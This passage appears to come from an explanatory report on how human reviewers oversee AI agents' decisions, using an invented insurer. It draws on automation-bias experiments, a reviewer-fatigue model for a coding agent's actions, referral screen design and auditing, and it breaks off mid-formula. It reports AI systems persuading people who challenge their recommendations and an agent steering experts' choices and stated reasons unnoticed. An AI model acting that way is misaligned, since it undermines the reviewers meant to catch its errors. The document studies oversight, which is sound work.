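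The same reasoning applies to the choice of reviewers. Among the about 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. When the agent is usually right, the harm from those extra rejections could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so hiring sceptics might not produce the same result.

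Offering the most accurate 10% of participants a £0.75 bonus had no consistent effect, although reviewers might respond differently to a larger reward. Whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong also made no difference. Participants spent almost the same time on wrong values as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so their review times would not have shown which errors they had noticed.

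The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot separate automation bias from task difficulty. A participant who missed a broken definition may have trusted the AI, or may have made the same mistake without it. The participants also had no professional training in emissions accounting and faced no consequences for wrong answers.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have professional knowledge. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on using LLMs and evaluating their output. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

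Doctors given sound LLM recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the difference on cases with flawed recommendations was probably larger than these averages.

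NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Consultation was voluntary, whereas a reviewer usually receives the agent's recommendation with the file, so the recommendation could influence a larger share of reviewers. The trial was also small, and its scores don't measure how often participants caught errors, because the rubric gave credit for reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

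Both groups used ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference combines the benefit of sound advice to one group with any harm that flawed advice did to the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which included a baseline without AI, suggests that both effects are real. In a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals, correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support lowered their accuracy below the baseline.

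The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

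This matters for an insurer that saves money by having junior staff settle the easier referrals. In the previous example, two tiers of reviewers cut the monthly cost by $18,000, with junior staff settling 1,500 cases. Suppose the agent's recommendation is wrong in 10% of those cases, and the gap between junior and senior reviewers is as large as among the radiologists. The junior reviewers would miss about 39 errors that senior ones would have caught. At $400 each, these would cost about $15,400, most of the saving. Radiology percentages will not carry over exactly to underwriting, but an insurer should compare its tiers' catch rates before counting the money saved.

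### Harsh marks and biased recommendations

A harsh mark from an AI grader resembles an agent's proposed decline, because both leave someone worse off than they deserve. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct wrong marks. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an algorithm. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others, so the proposed mark was always three points too low or too high.

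When the proposed mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark if the proposal was labelled as the algorithm's and 1.4 points if it was labelled as a colleague's. After adjustment, the teachers' distance from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too high, the average distance was 1.8 points for the algorithm and 1.9 for the colleague, and the difference was not significant.

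The AI label therefore made a fairly small difference, and only to harsh marks. Reviewers left much of the error in place even when the mark was labelled as a colleague's, although the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. An insurer's reviewers might defer to a junior employee's draft decisions about as much as to an agent's. The gaps were also larger for generous marks than for harsh ones under both labels, so the results are no reason to assume that reviewers will correct wrongful approvals more readily than wrongful declines.

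The difference between labels was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, although the comparisons between groups were uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh algorithm seems more competent, but this explanation is tentative because teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios and gave these ratings after choosing a mark. Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often teachers would have changed a correct mark to a wrong one.

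Some errors are visible only across many cases. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people completed 1,526 hiring exercises. In each exercise, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. Without recommendations, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When a simulated AI was severely biased towards one racial group, their choices matched its picks about 90% of the time, according to *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025).

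Norton reports that distrusting the AI gave people little protection, since even those who rated it as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. People had less than a minute per applicant, whereas the invented insurer allows 20 minutes for a referral. But more time per case may not help reviewers notice this kind of error. A reviewer who sees one application from a foreign-born shopkeeper may find the agent's reasons for declining it plausible, and would need to see many applications to notice that the agent declines such owners more often.

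### When people ignore good advice

People can also give an AI's answer too little weight. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* recounts that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning on written cases, even though the model did well when it worked alone. A later trial found a modest improvement, but the doctors in the first trial evidently did not use some of the model's good advice.

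*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics that compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A program that tried to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show how often they caught its errors, because doctors who checked its assessment carefully and doctors who ignored it could both have produced these results.

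People sometimes reject good advice because they have seen the system fail. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performed better than humans overall. A reviewer who remembers one absurd recommendation about a bakery may start to overrule sound ones.

Reviewers can cancel most of the benefit of review by overturning a small share of the agent's correct recommendations. Suppose the agent's recommendation is wrong in 100 of 1,000 referrals, and reviewers correct half of those errors but overturn 5% of the 900 correct recommendations. They remove 50 errors and add 45, a net reduction of five. At $400 per error, that reduction is worth $2,000, while the reviews cost $20,000.

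### How closely the experiments resemble referral work

| Reviewers | Task | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Important difference from a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,784 online workers | Check one value against a table | 4 of 7 | No professional knowledge or responsibility |
| 44 doctors | Diagnose written cases | 3 of 6 in one group | Doctors could choose whether to consult the AI |
| 27 radiologists | Rate mammograms | 12 of 40 | Images instead of case files and a policy |
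| 1,339 teachers | Mark one exercise | All | A checklist supplied the answer |
| 528 hiring participants | Choose three of five applicants | Varied levels of bias | Less than a minute per applicant |

None of these experiments had an agent that chose which cases to send. A reviewer who receives a case referred for low confidence knows that the agent is unsure and may look more closely, but gets no such warning when a rule requires the referral, such as one for every proposed decline. Reviewers could therefore have a high catch rate for one reason code and a low one for another, and the table has no figures on the size of any such difference.

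The AI systems were also simulated or are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder for a person to spot. Suppose an agent makes 60 misreadings and 60 errors in applying definitions, and reviewers catch 80% of the misreadings and 31% of the definition errors, roughly as in the emissions experiment. They catch about 56% of all the errors. If a new model makes only 10 misreadings but still makes 60 definition errors, the catch rate falls to about 38%, even though the reviewers are no less careful. The number of uncaught errors still falls, from about 53 to 43.

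Training and warnings may change these results. In a newer trial of 72 doctors, cues about the accuracy of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

### Denials at Cigna and approvals of software agents

The best-known field evidence of cursory review concerns conventional software, not LLMs. In 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a process that the US health insurer Cigna used to check whether the procedure on a claim matched the patient's diagnosis. Doctors signed off on the resulting denials. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* recounts the reporting that PxDx denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, and that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100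 hours in total.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also described PxDx as a simple process that "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

Policyholders in California sued Cigna in July 2023, according to the list of filings in Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al*. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge dismissed part of the case in March 2025 but let some claims proceed, including one that Cigna had failed in its duty to have a medical director evaluate whether care was necessary. A dismissal in August 2026 removed one plaintiff and left the other two plaintiffs' claims in place, under the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

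Later that month, the two sides were still taking witness testimony, and no court had decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to represent other policyholders, with written arguments on that request continuing until March 2027.

If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files. This differs from the automation bias in the experiments, where people looked at the evidence and still followed the machine. Better explanations or training would do little for a reviewer who never opens the file. The figure does not show how many denials were wrong, since a fixed rule that compares codes can give the right answer without a doctor.

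The number of appeals is a poor guide to those errors. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of Cigna's policyholders appeal a denied claim, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. If so, the company's appeal figures would miss nearly all wrongful denials. Appeals are far more common in some other programmes, such as Medicare Advantage.

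More recent evidence on how people supervise LLM agents comes from software development. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers found it hard to review code that agents had written and sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers choose "efficient, not perfect" oversight. Interviews with so few people cannot establish how often developers approve agents' requests.

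Initial approvals can also overstate how much of an agent's work people finally accept. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions but eventually kept only 52% of them. Unlike code, which developers can revise later, an insurer's decision may reach a bakery as soon as the reviewer clicks "approve". The insurer should therefore count corrections made after the decision as well as changes made during the review.

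### What an agreement rate can hide

An institution can easily measure how often its reviewers agree with the agent, but teams with the same high agreement rate can differ greatly in how well they catch the agent's errors. Each team in the table reviews 1,000 referrals and changes 30 of the agent's recommendations, so each has an agreement rate of 97%.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
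| Wrong recommendations received | 30 | 120 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 25% | 12% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 90 | 106 |

Team A agrees with the agent because the agent is usually right. Team B misses three-quarters of the errors. Team C leaves the insurer with more wrong decisions than if nobody had reviewed the cases, because it adds more errors than it removes. The agreement rate is

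1 − e × d − (1 − e) × h,

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and d and h are again the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overturning. One measured number cannot determine three unknown ones.

A low agreement rate doesn't prove careful review either. Most participants who saw the BlackBerry table wrongly disagreed with the AI. Agreement could fall because reviewers have become more alert, the agent has become worse, or a new team has misunderstood the policy.

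To distinguish between these explanations, the insurer needs some cases where it knows the right answer from a source other than the reviewers who saw the agent's recommendation. Suppose it learns that 50 of 500 recommendations were wrong, and that reviewers changed 20 of those 50 and nine of the 450 correct ones. The catch rate is 40% and the rate of wrongful overturning is 2%. The insurer could not have calculated either rate from the agreement rate alone, which is 94.2% for the same cases.

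### Long queues and rare errors

Prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions, allergies and unsafe doses, but many of the warnings do not matter for the particular patient. Doctors who routinely dismiss such warnings may also dismiss an important one, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Trusting the Tool* notes, from research on human factors, that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid. But dismissing a warning can be the right decision, so the share of warnings that doctors override has the same weakness as an agreement rate.

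Unnecessary referrals could have a similar effect. In the earlier breakdown of the invented insurer's queue, reviewers changed only seven of the 700 decisions that the agent referred because the building type was "other". A reviewer who has approved dozens of harmless sheds and kiosks may check the next building less carefully, even if it has a serious fire risk.

Rare errors are harder to catch, even for reviewers who aren't tired. In visual searches, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. An insurer's reviewers may be subject to a similar effect. Eight people who share 2,500 referrals a month see about 16 a day each, so if 1% of the recommendations are wrong, each reviewer receives a wrong one about once every six working days.

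In the experiments with doctors, radiologists, teachers and online workers, participants who received flawed advice saw an AI that was wrong in 30% to 100% of its answers. Their catch rates may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in a queue where nearly every recommendation is right. A better agent may also make reviewers less watchful, which would offset part of its benefit. Suppose an upgrade cuts wrong recommendations from 100 to 50 per 1,000 referrals, but the reviewers' catch rate falls from 50% to 30%. Wrong decisions after review would then fall from 50 to 35, rather than to the 25 that a constant catch rate would give.

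A long queue can also leave some cases unreviewed. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (2026) simulated this with LLM auditors that checked another agent's decisions. Under a heavy load, the auditors reached far fewer cases, but the quality of their reviews barely changed. They caught 79.2% of biased decisions when they checked the riskiest cases first, compared with 56.2% when they did not, although the difference could have been due to chance. LLM auditors do not tire as people do, so the simulation isolates the effect of limited capacity from that of fatigue.

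### A model of a tiring reviewer

More referrals can make a system less safe if each one leaves the reviewer less able to check the next. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* by simulating a reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions, such as deleting files or releasing software. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, 42 as safe to run automatically and 83 as needing approval or blocking. An LLM gave the less obvious actions a risk score, and the system sent every action above a chosen score to the simulated reviewer.

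The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, C. After that, the chance of catching one on review number n is

1 − 0.02 × (n − C),

but never less than 20%. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the referral rate to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

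| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best referral rate | Dangerous actions missed at the best rate | Dangerous actions missed if the system refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action was worse than referring about two-thirds of them. At low referral rates, the system allowed too many dangerous actions. At high rates, harmless actions used up attention that the reviewer needed for dangerous ones. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and states that the result follows directly from this assumption. The levels in the table are also poor estimates of real performance, since the 125 actions were deliberately difficult and real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh.

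The simulated reviewer never rests, but a real one might recover overnight. At the invented insurer, such a reviewer would handle 16 referrals a day and never reach a limit of 25, so the model would predict no loss from fatigue. However, a case file that takes 20 minutes to review may be more tiring than a request to delete a file, so the limit could be much lower. Turan also restricts the argument to subjective judgements whose outcomes emerge late. Where the truth eventually becomes clear, as with bank fraud, an institution can compare the software's and the reviewers' decisions against it and use whichever is more accurate.

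The order of the reviews matters as much as their number. In this model, fatigue depends only on how many cases the reviewer has already seen. If the reviewer checked the riskiest cases first, adding harmless ones at the end would not affect the earlier reviews. The reviewer would then no longer miss more dangerous actions when the agent refers everything than when it refers two-thirds. A coding agent's requests arrive one at a time and often need an immediate answer, so its reviewer cannot sort them. An insurer can sort each morning's queue, as long as the less risky cases still meet their deadlines.

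## Preparing the referral for the reviewer

The reviewer works from what the designer puts on the screen. The designer must choose whether to show the agent's provisional answer, whether to mention that the agent declined to decide, how to state the reason, what evidence to attach, and how to order it all. Two experiments are directly relevant to the first two choices because their participants received cases that a model had declined to decide.

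### Showing or hiding the provisional answer

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online participants whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs that an image model had left unclassified. The researchers varied the message beside each photograph.

| Message beside the photograph | Correct answers |
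|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages the researchers published. Participants were more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred, perhaps because they assumed the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, although the researchers did not measure how long they spent. Seeing the model's prediction made them less accurate. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. The model and the participants tended to fail on the same photographs, and participants followed the model more when they were unsure.

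The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would improve accuracy whenever fewer than 37% of predictions were wrong. An insurer's agent may well have an error rate below 37% on the cases it refers. But a correct prediction helps only reviewers who would otherwise have got the case wrong. Wrong answers were common among these participants, who did little better than chance, and should be rarer among underwriters. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data, other uses or more expert reviewers.

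Whether the agent should show the reviewer an answer depends on why it referred the case. If a decisive fact is missing, the agent has no basis for an answer and should not show one. Showing an answer could also discourage the reviewer from asking for the fact. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. When AI was available, participants almost never declined, whether they had requested the advice or it appeared automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy weakened the effect but did not remove it.

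When no policy covers a case, an agent that shows the reviewer its answer may end up setting the policy. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent. On four choices of method, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, picked at random. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. The agent was also assigned a preference on the final policy recommendation, but this had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. When the researchers asked for reasons, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. An underwriter's written reasons for declining the bakery with the scooter batteries may likewise come from the agent, even if they read like an independent judgement.

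### When the agent leaves part of the case open

The model in the wildlife experiment had only one question to answer or decline, but a case file raises many, and an agent may answer most of them and leave one open. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment. An AI model scored the likelihood of each cause.

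Each clinician treated nine patients described in writing, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of any prediction the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. The table covers only the marked predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
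| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points of lost accuracy, and the remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant. Unneeded treatments fell almost to their level without AI. Missed treatments did not fall, and their rise from 31% to 42% was significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read "defers" as "no diagnosis", although everyone in that group had first confirmed that it did not mean this. The causes that the model scored may also have come to mind more easily.

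Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, plus enough right ones to make up about 11% of the total. An insurer's agent has to rely on its confidence score, which is far less precise. In the invented insurer's queue described earlier, reviewers changed 50 of the 500 decisions that the agent referred for low confidence, so hiding all 500 answers would hide 450 that reviewers accepted. The experiment also didn't test withholding predictions without a message, so it doesn't show whether the message itself helped.

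For a designer, the main risk is that a reviewer takes missing information to mean there is no problem. If the agent marks a bakery's construction, payroll and claims history as checked but leaves the sprinkler field empty, the reviewer may assume the sprinklers are fine. The field should display "not assessed", and the reviewer should have to fill it in or ask the applicant before deciding.

### Reason codes and the sentences that go with them

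A code such as "missing fact" is enough for counting referrals, but the reviewer also needs to know which fact is missing. Each code can have a template that the program completes with details of the case. The last column of the table suggests when to show the provisional answer.

| Reason code | What the reviewer reads | Provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The application gives no floor area for the grocery | None |
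| Conflicting sources | The application lists 8 employees and the payroll return lists 14 | None |
| Policy gap | The policy has no rule on storing scooter batteries | None, but an argument for each outcome |
| Low confidence | Repeated runs disagreed on whether the café's seating counts as grocery space | After the reviewer's own decision |
| Large amount | The requested limit is above the cap for automated decisions | After the reviewer's own decision |
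| Building type is "other" | The building is a converted shipping container | From the start, if it is nearly always right |

The check that triggered the referral should set the code, because an LLM that explains the referral afterwards may give a vague reason, as Santander's LLM sometimes did. If several checks fail, the reviewer should see all the codes. A reviewer who sees only "large amount" may approve the sum without learning that two sources disagree about the payroll.

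A referral code such as "proposed decline" reveals the agent's recommendation before the reviewer opens the file. The insurer could instead use a neutral code, such as "outcome needs review", and mix in some proposed approvals. Adding 300 approvals to the 1,500 declines would take 100 hours and cost $6,000 a month. Reviewers could still guess that most of the cases were declines, but they would have some reason to check each one.

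### Written explanations and visible reasoning

An LLM can also write a paragraph supporting its recommendation. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested the effect on 228 people who screened 48 real entries to a global health competition. The evaluators made some decisions without AI and others with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, either alone or with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to choose what it recommended. Adding the rationale made them more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions.

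Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the 2026 version of the study, recommendations improved evaluators' decisions only when they came without rationales. The 2025 version had found an improvement with or without rationales. The rationales had the most influence when GPT-4 recommended rejection. They led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced, and made them less likely to overrule a wrong recommendation. The study counted a recommendation as wrong if the panel disagreed with it.

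An insurer that refers every proposed decline would attach rationales to this kind of recommendation. A rationale's effect may also depend on its subject. In an earlier draft of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), rationales made no difference when the AI rejected an entry on objective grounds, but when it rejected one on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. A paragraph on whether a workshop has "adequate" ventilation could therefore sway a reviewer more than one on its floor area.

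Showing the model's reasoning has a similar effect, even on people who have information the model lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 online participants act as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI were both given ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI lacked. In every round, participants made their own decision, then a final one after seeing the AI's recommendation.

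| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants still used their extra knowledge, but they gained less from it when they could see the reasoning. Shortening the reasoning made little difference. The loss of 2 to 3 points may overstate the harm, because visible reasoning also made participants slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, which left less room for improvement. The task was also artificial, since a formula determined the right answers. But a reviewer who has visited the applicant's street, or remembers the broker's last three files, has the same kind of private knowledge and could also underuse it.

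Other experiments give little reason to expect a benefit from persuasive prose. Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were and found no meaningful change in accuracy compared with a bare prediction. The narratives increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which people recovered from 16.2% of a model's errors after a fluent explanation and 37.5% after seeing only the model's estimated chance of being right. However, the researchers reported in a revised version of their paper that the differences between their four kinds of support were not statistically significant.

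Leaving out every explanation could also keep reviewers from noticing discrimination. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a lending experiment in which participants were more likely to overrule an AI when explanations revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A lender should therefore display the factors behind a recommendation by default, since reviewers may have a reason not to open an optional panel. A list of factors also gives reviewers something specific to check, which a fluent paragraph may not.

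If reviewers can instead question the agent in a chat window, it may persuade them to accept its recommendation. Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote a study of how generative AI persuades people who challenge it, told MIT Sloan that such behaviour compromises the whole idea of human review. A safer use of the model is to have it argue against its own recommendation, much as *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using LLMs as devil's advocates for AI explanations. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the innovation study's researchers suggest testing a similar idea, in which the model gives reasons for and against each option. This approach suits policy gaps, but it remains a proposal.

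### Accuracy cues

The best evidence for adding information to the reviewer's screen comes from the trial of 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each case rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. The doctors who saw this extra information had diagnostic scores 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

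The trial tested both cues together, so either one could account for the gain. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which gave the doctors unusually many errors to catch. In a real queue, the value of a traffic light depends on how many of the errors it marks red. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers would catch 50 of them without a traffic light. With one, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because green makes them relax. If 70 of the errors are marked red, reviewers catch 62. If only 40 are, they catch 44, which is fewer than they would catch without the traffic light. LLMs from different companies often make the same mistakes, so an LLM that sets the colours may mark many of the errors green. The insurer should therefore measure the share of errors marked red on old cases before showing reviewers any colours.

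### Evidence the reviewer can check

The referral should quote the passage from the file and the policy clause it bears on, each with a link to the page. A paraphrase is less useful because it would pass any misreading by the agent on to the reviewer. The referral should also list the searches that found nothing, so that the reviewer doesn't repeat them.

Several documents may repeat the same piece of evidence. If the application, the broker's email and the agent's summary all list eight employees, the broker may have copied the number from the application and the agent from the email. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports that MIT researchers found people can mistake an AI's reading of the same evidence for an independent second opinion. The reviewer's screen should group facts by their original source and keep the agent's summary separate from the sources.

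### Two referrals for the same grocery

The grocery and café with the unknown floor area shows how these choices combine. The shop's name and the other details below are invented. One version of the referral invites agreement:

> Elm Street Market: recommend ACCEPT
>
> This established neighbourhood grocery and café is a good match for our standard package. It has had no claims in five years, and its premises appear modest in size, in line with similar shops in the area.
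>
> Reason for referral: routine review
>
> Approve | Override

The other asks a question:

> Elm Street Market: the agent has not decided this case
>
> Reason for referral: missing fact (grocery floor area)
>
> Question: What is the floor area of the grocery section, and what is your source?
>
> Policy, section 4.2: Groceries must occupy less than 5,000 square feet.
>
> Application, page 2: Neighbourhood grocery and café in a mixed-use building. No area given.
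>
> Searched without result: property records, the shop's website
>
> Not assessed: whether the shop qualifies as a grocery
>
> Does anything else in the file affect the decision?
>
> Accept | Decline | Ask the applicant

The phrase "appear modest in size" in the first version could lead a reviewer to approve the shop without noticing that nobody knows its floor area. The precise question in the second version may draw attention away from the rest of the file, so a reviewer who finds the floor area could overlook a deep fryer in the café. The open question near the end is meant to prompt a wider look, but reviewers may learn to answer "no" automatically.

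| Feature of the second version | Basis |
|---|---|
| States that the agent has not decided | Experiment: it helped in Bondi and colleagues' study |
| Shows no provisional answer | Experiments: wrong answers lowered accuracy in Bondi and colleagues' and Jabbour and colleagues' studies |
| Gives no argument for accepting | Experiments: rationales raised compliance but not quality in Lane and colleagues' study |
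| Marks what the agent did not assess | Judgement, prompted by the missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' study |
| Offers "Ask the applicant" | Judgement, prompted by Marcoccia and colleagues' results |
| Asks a specific question and cites passages | Judgement |
| Ends with an open question | Judgement |

The experiments tested these features separately and on other tasks, so the insurer should compare the two complete versions with its own staff. It could use old cases in which the agent's recommendation is known to be wrong. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, it would need about 170 such cases for each version, along with enough correct recommendations to keep reviewers from rejecting everything.

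### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

For low-confidence and high-value cases, the reviewer can read the question and the evidence, record a decision, and only then see the agent's answer. This order keeps the answer from shaping how the reviewer reads the file, but still lets the reviewer use it to catch a mistake, such as an overlooked page. The agent can still influence the final decision. Chen and colleagues' participants always decided alone first, but visible reasoning still pulled their final decisions towards the AI. The system should therefore keep the first and final decisions and ask any reviewer who switches to cite the passage that changed their mind.

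If the comparison added three minutes to each of the invented insurer's 2,500 monthly referrals, it would take 125 hours and cost $7,500 a month, so it would have to prevent 19 mistakes a month to pay for itself. It would also fill almost all of the eight reviewers' spare time, and the insurer would need a ninth reviewer to keep the queue short. If reviewers now save time by starting from the agent's answer, reaching their own decision first might add ten minutes instead of three. The comparison would then cost $25,000 a month and have to prevent 63 mistakes.

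Limiting the procedure to the 500 low-confidence and 400 high-value referrals would be much cheaper. At three minutes each, it would take 45 extra hours a month and cost $2,700, about as much as seven average mistakes. A single wrong decision on a large policy would cost more, at $4,000.

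## Auditing both the referred and the automated cases

The design so far depends on estimates of how often the agent is right, which of its errors it refers, and how many of those the reviewers catch. Before launch, an insurer can check these estimates on cases with known answers. After launch, it has to pay people to review a sample of finished cases, including ones that no person has seen.

### Replaying past cases

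In a replay, the agent decides old applications and the insurer compares the agent's answers with the recorded outcomes. The original underwriter may have made a mistake, and the insurer never learns whether an applicant it declined would have made a claim. When the agent and the record disagree, two underwriters should decide the case again without seeing either answer. They should do the same for some cases where the agent and the record agree, since both may be wrong.

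A useless agent can have high overall accuracy. If the agent should accept 85% of applications, it can score 85% by accepting all of them. The insurer should therefore count errors separately among the applications the agent should accept, decline and refer.

A replay also gives the residual error to expect at each threshold. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives it as

residual error = w × (1 − m)/(1 − r),

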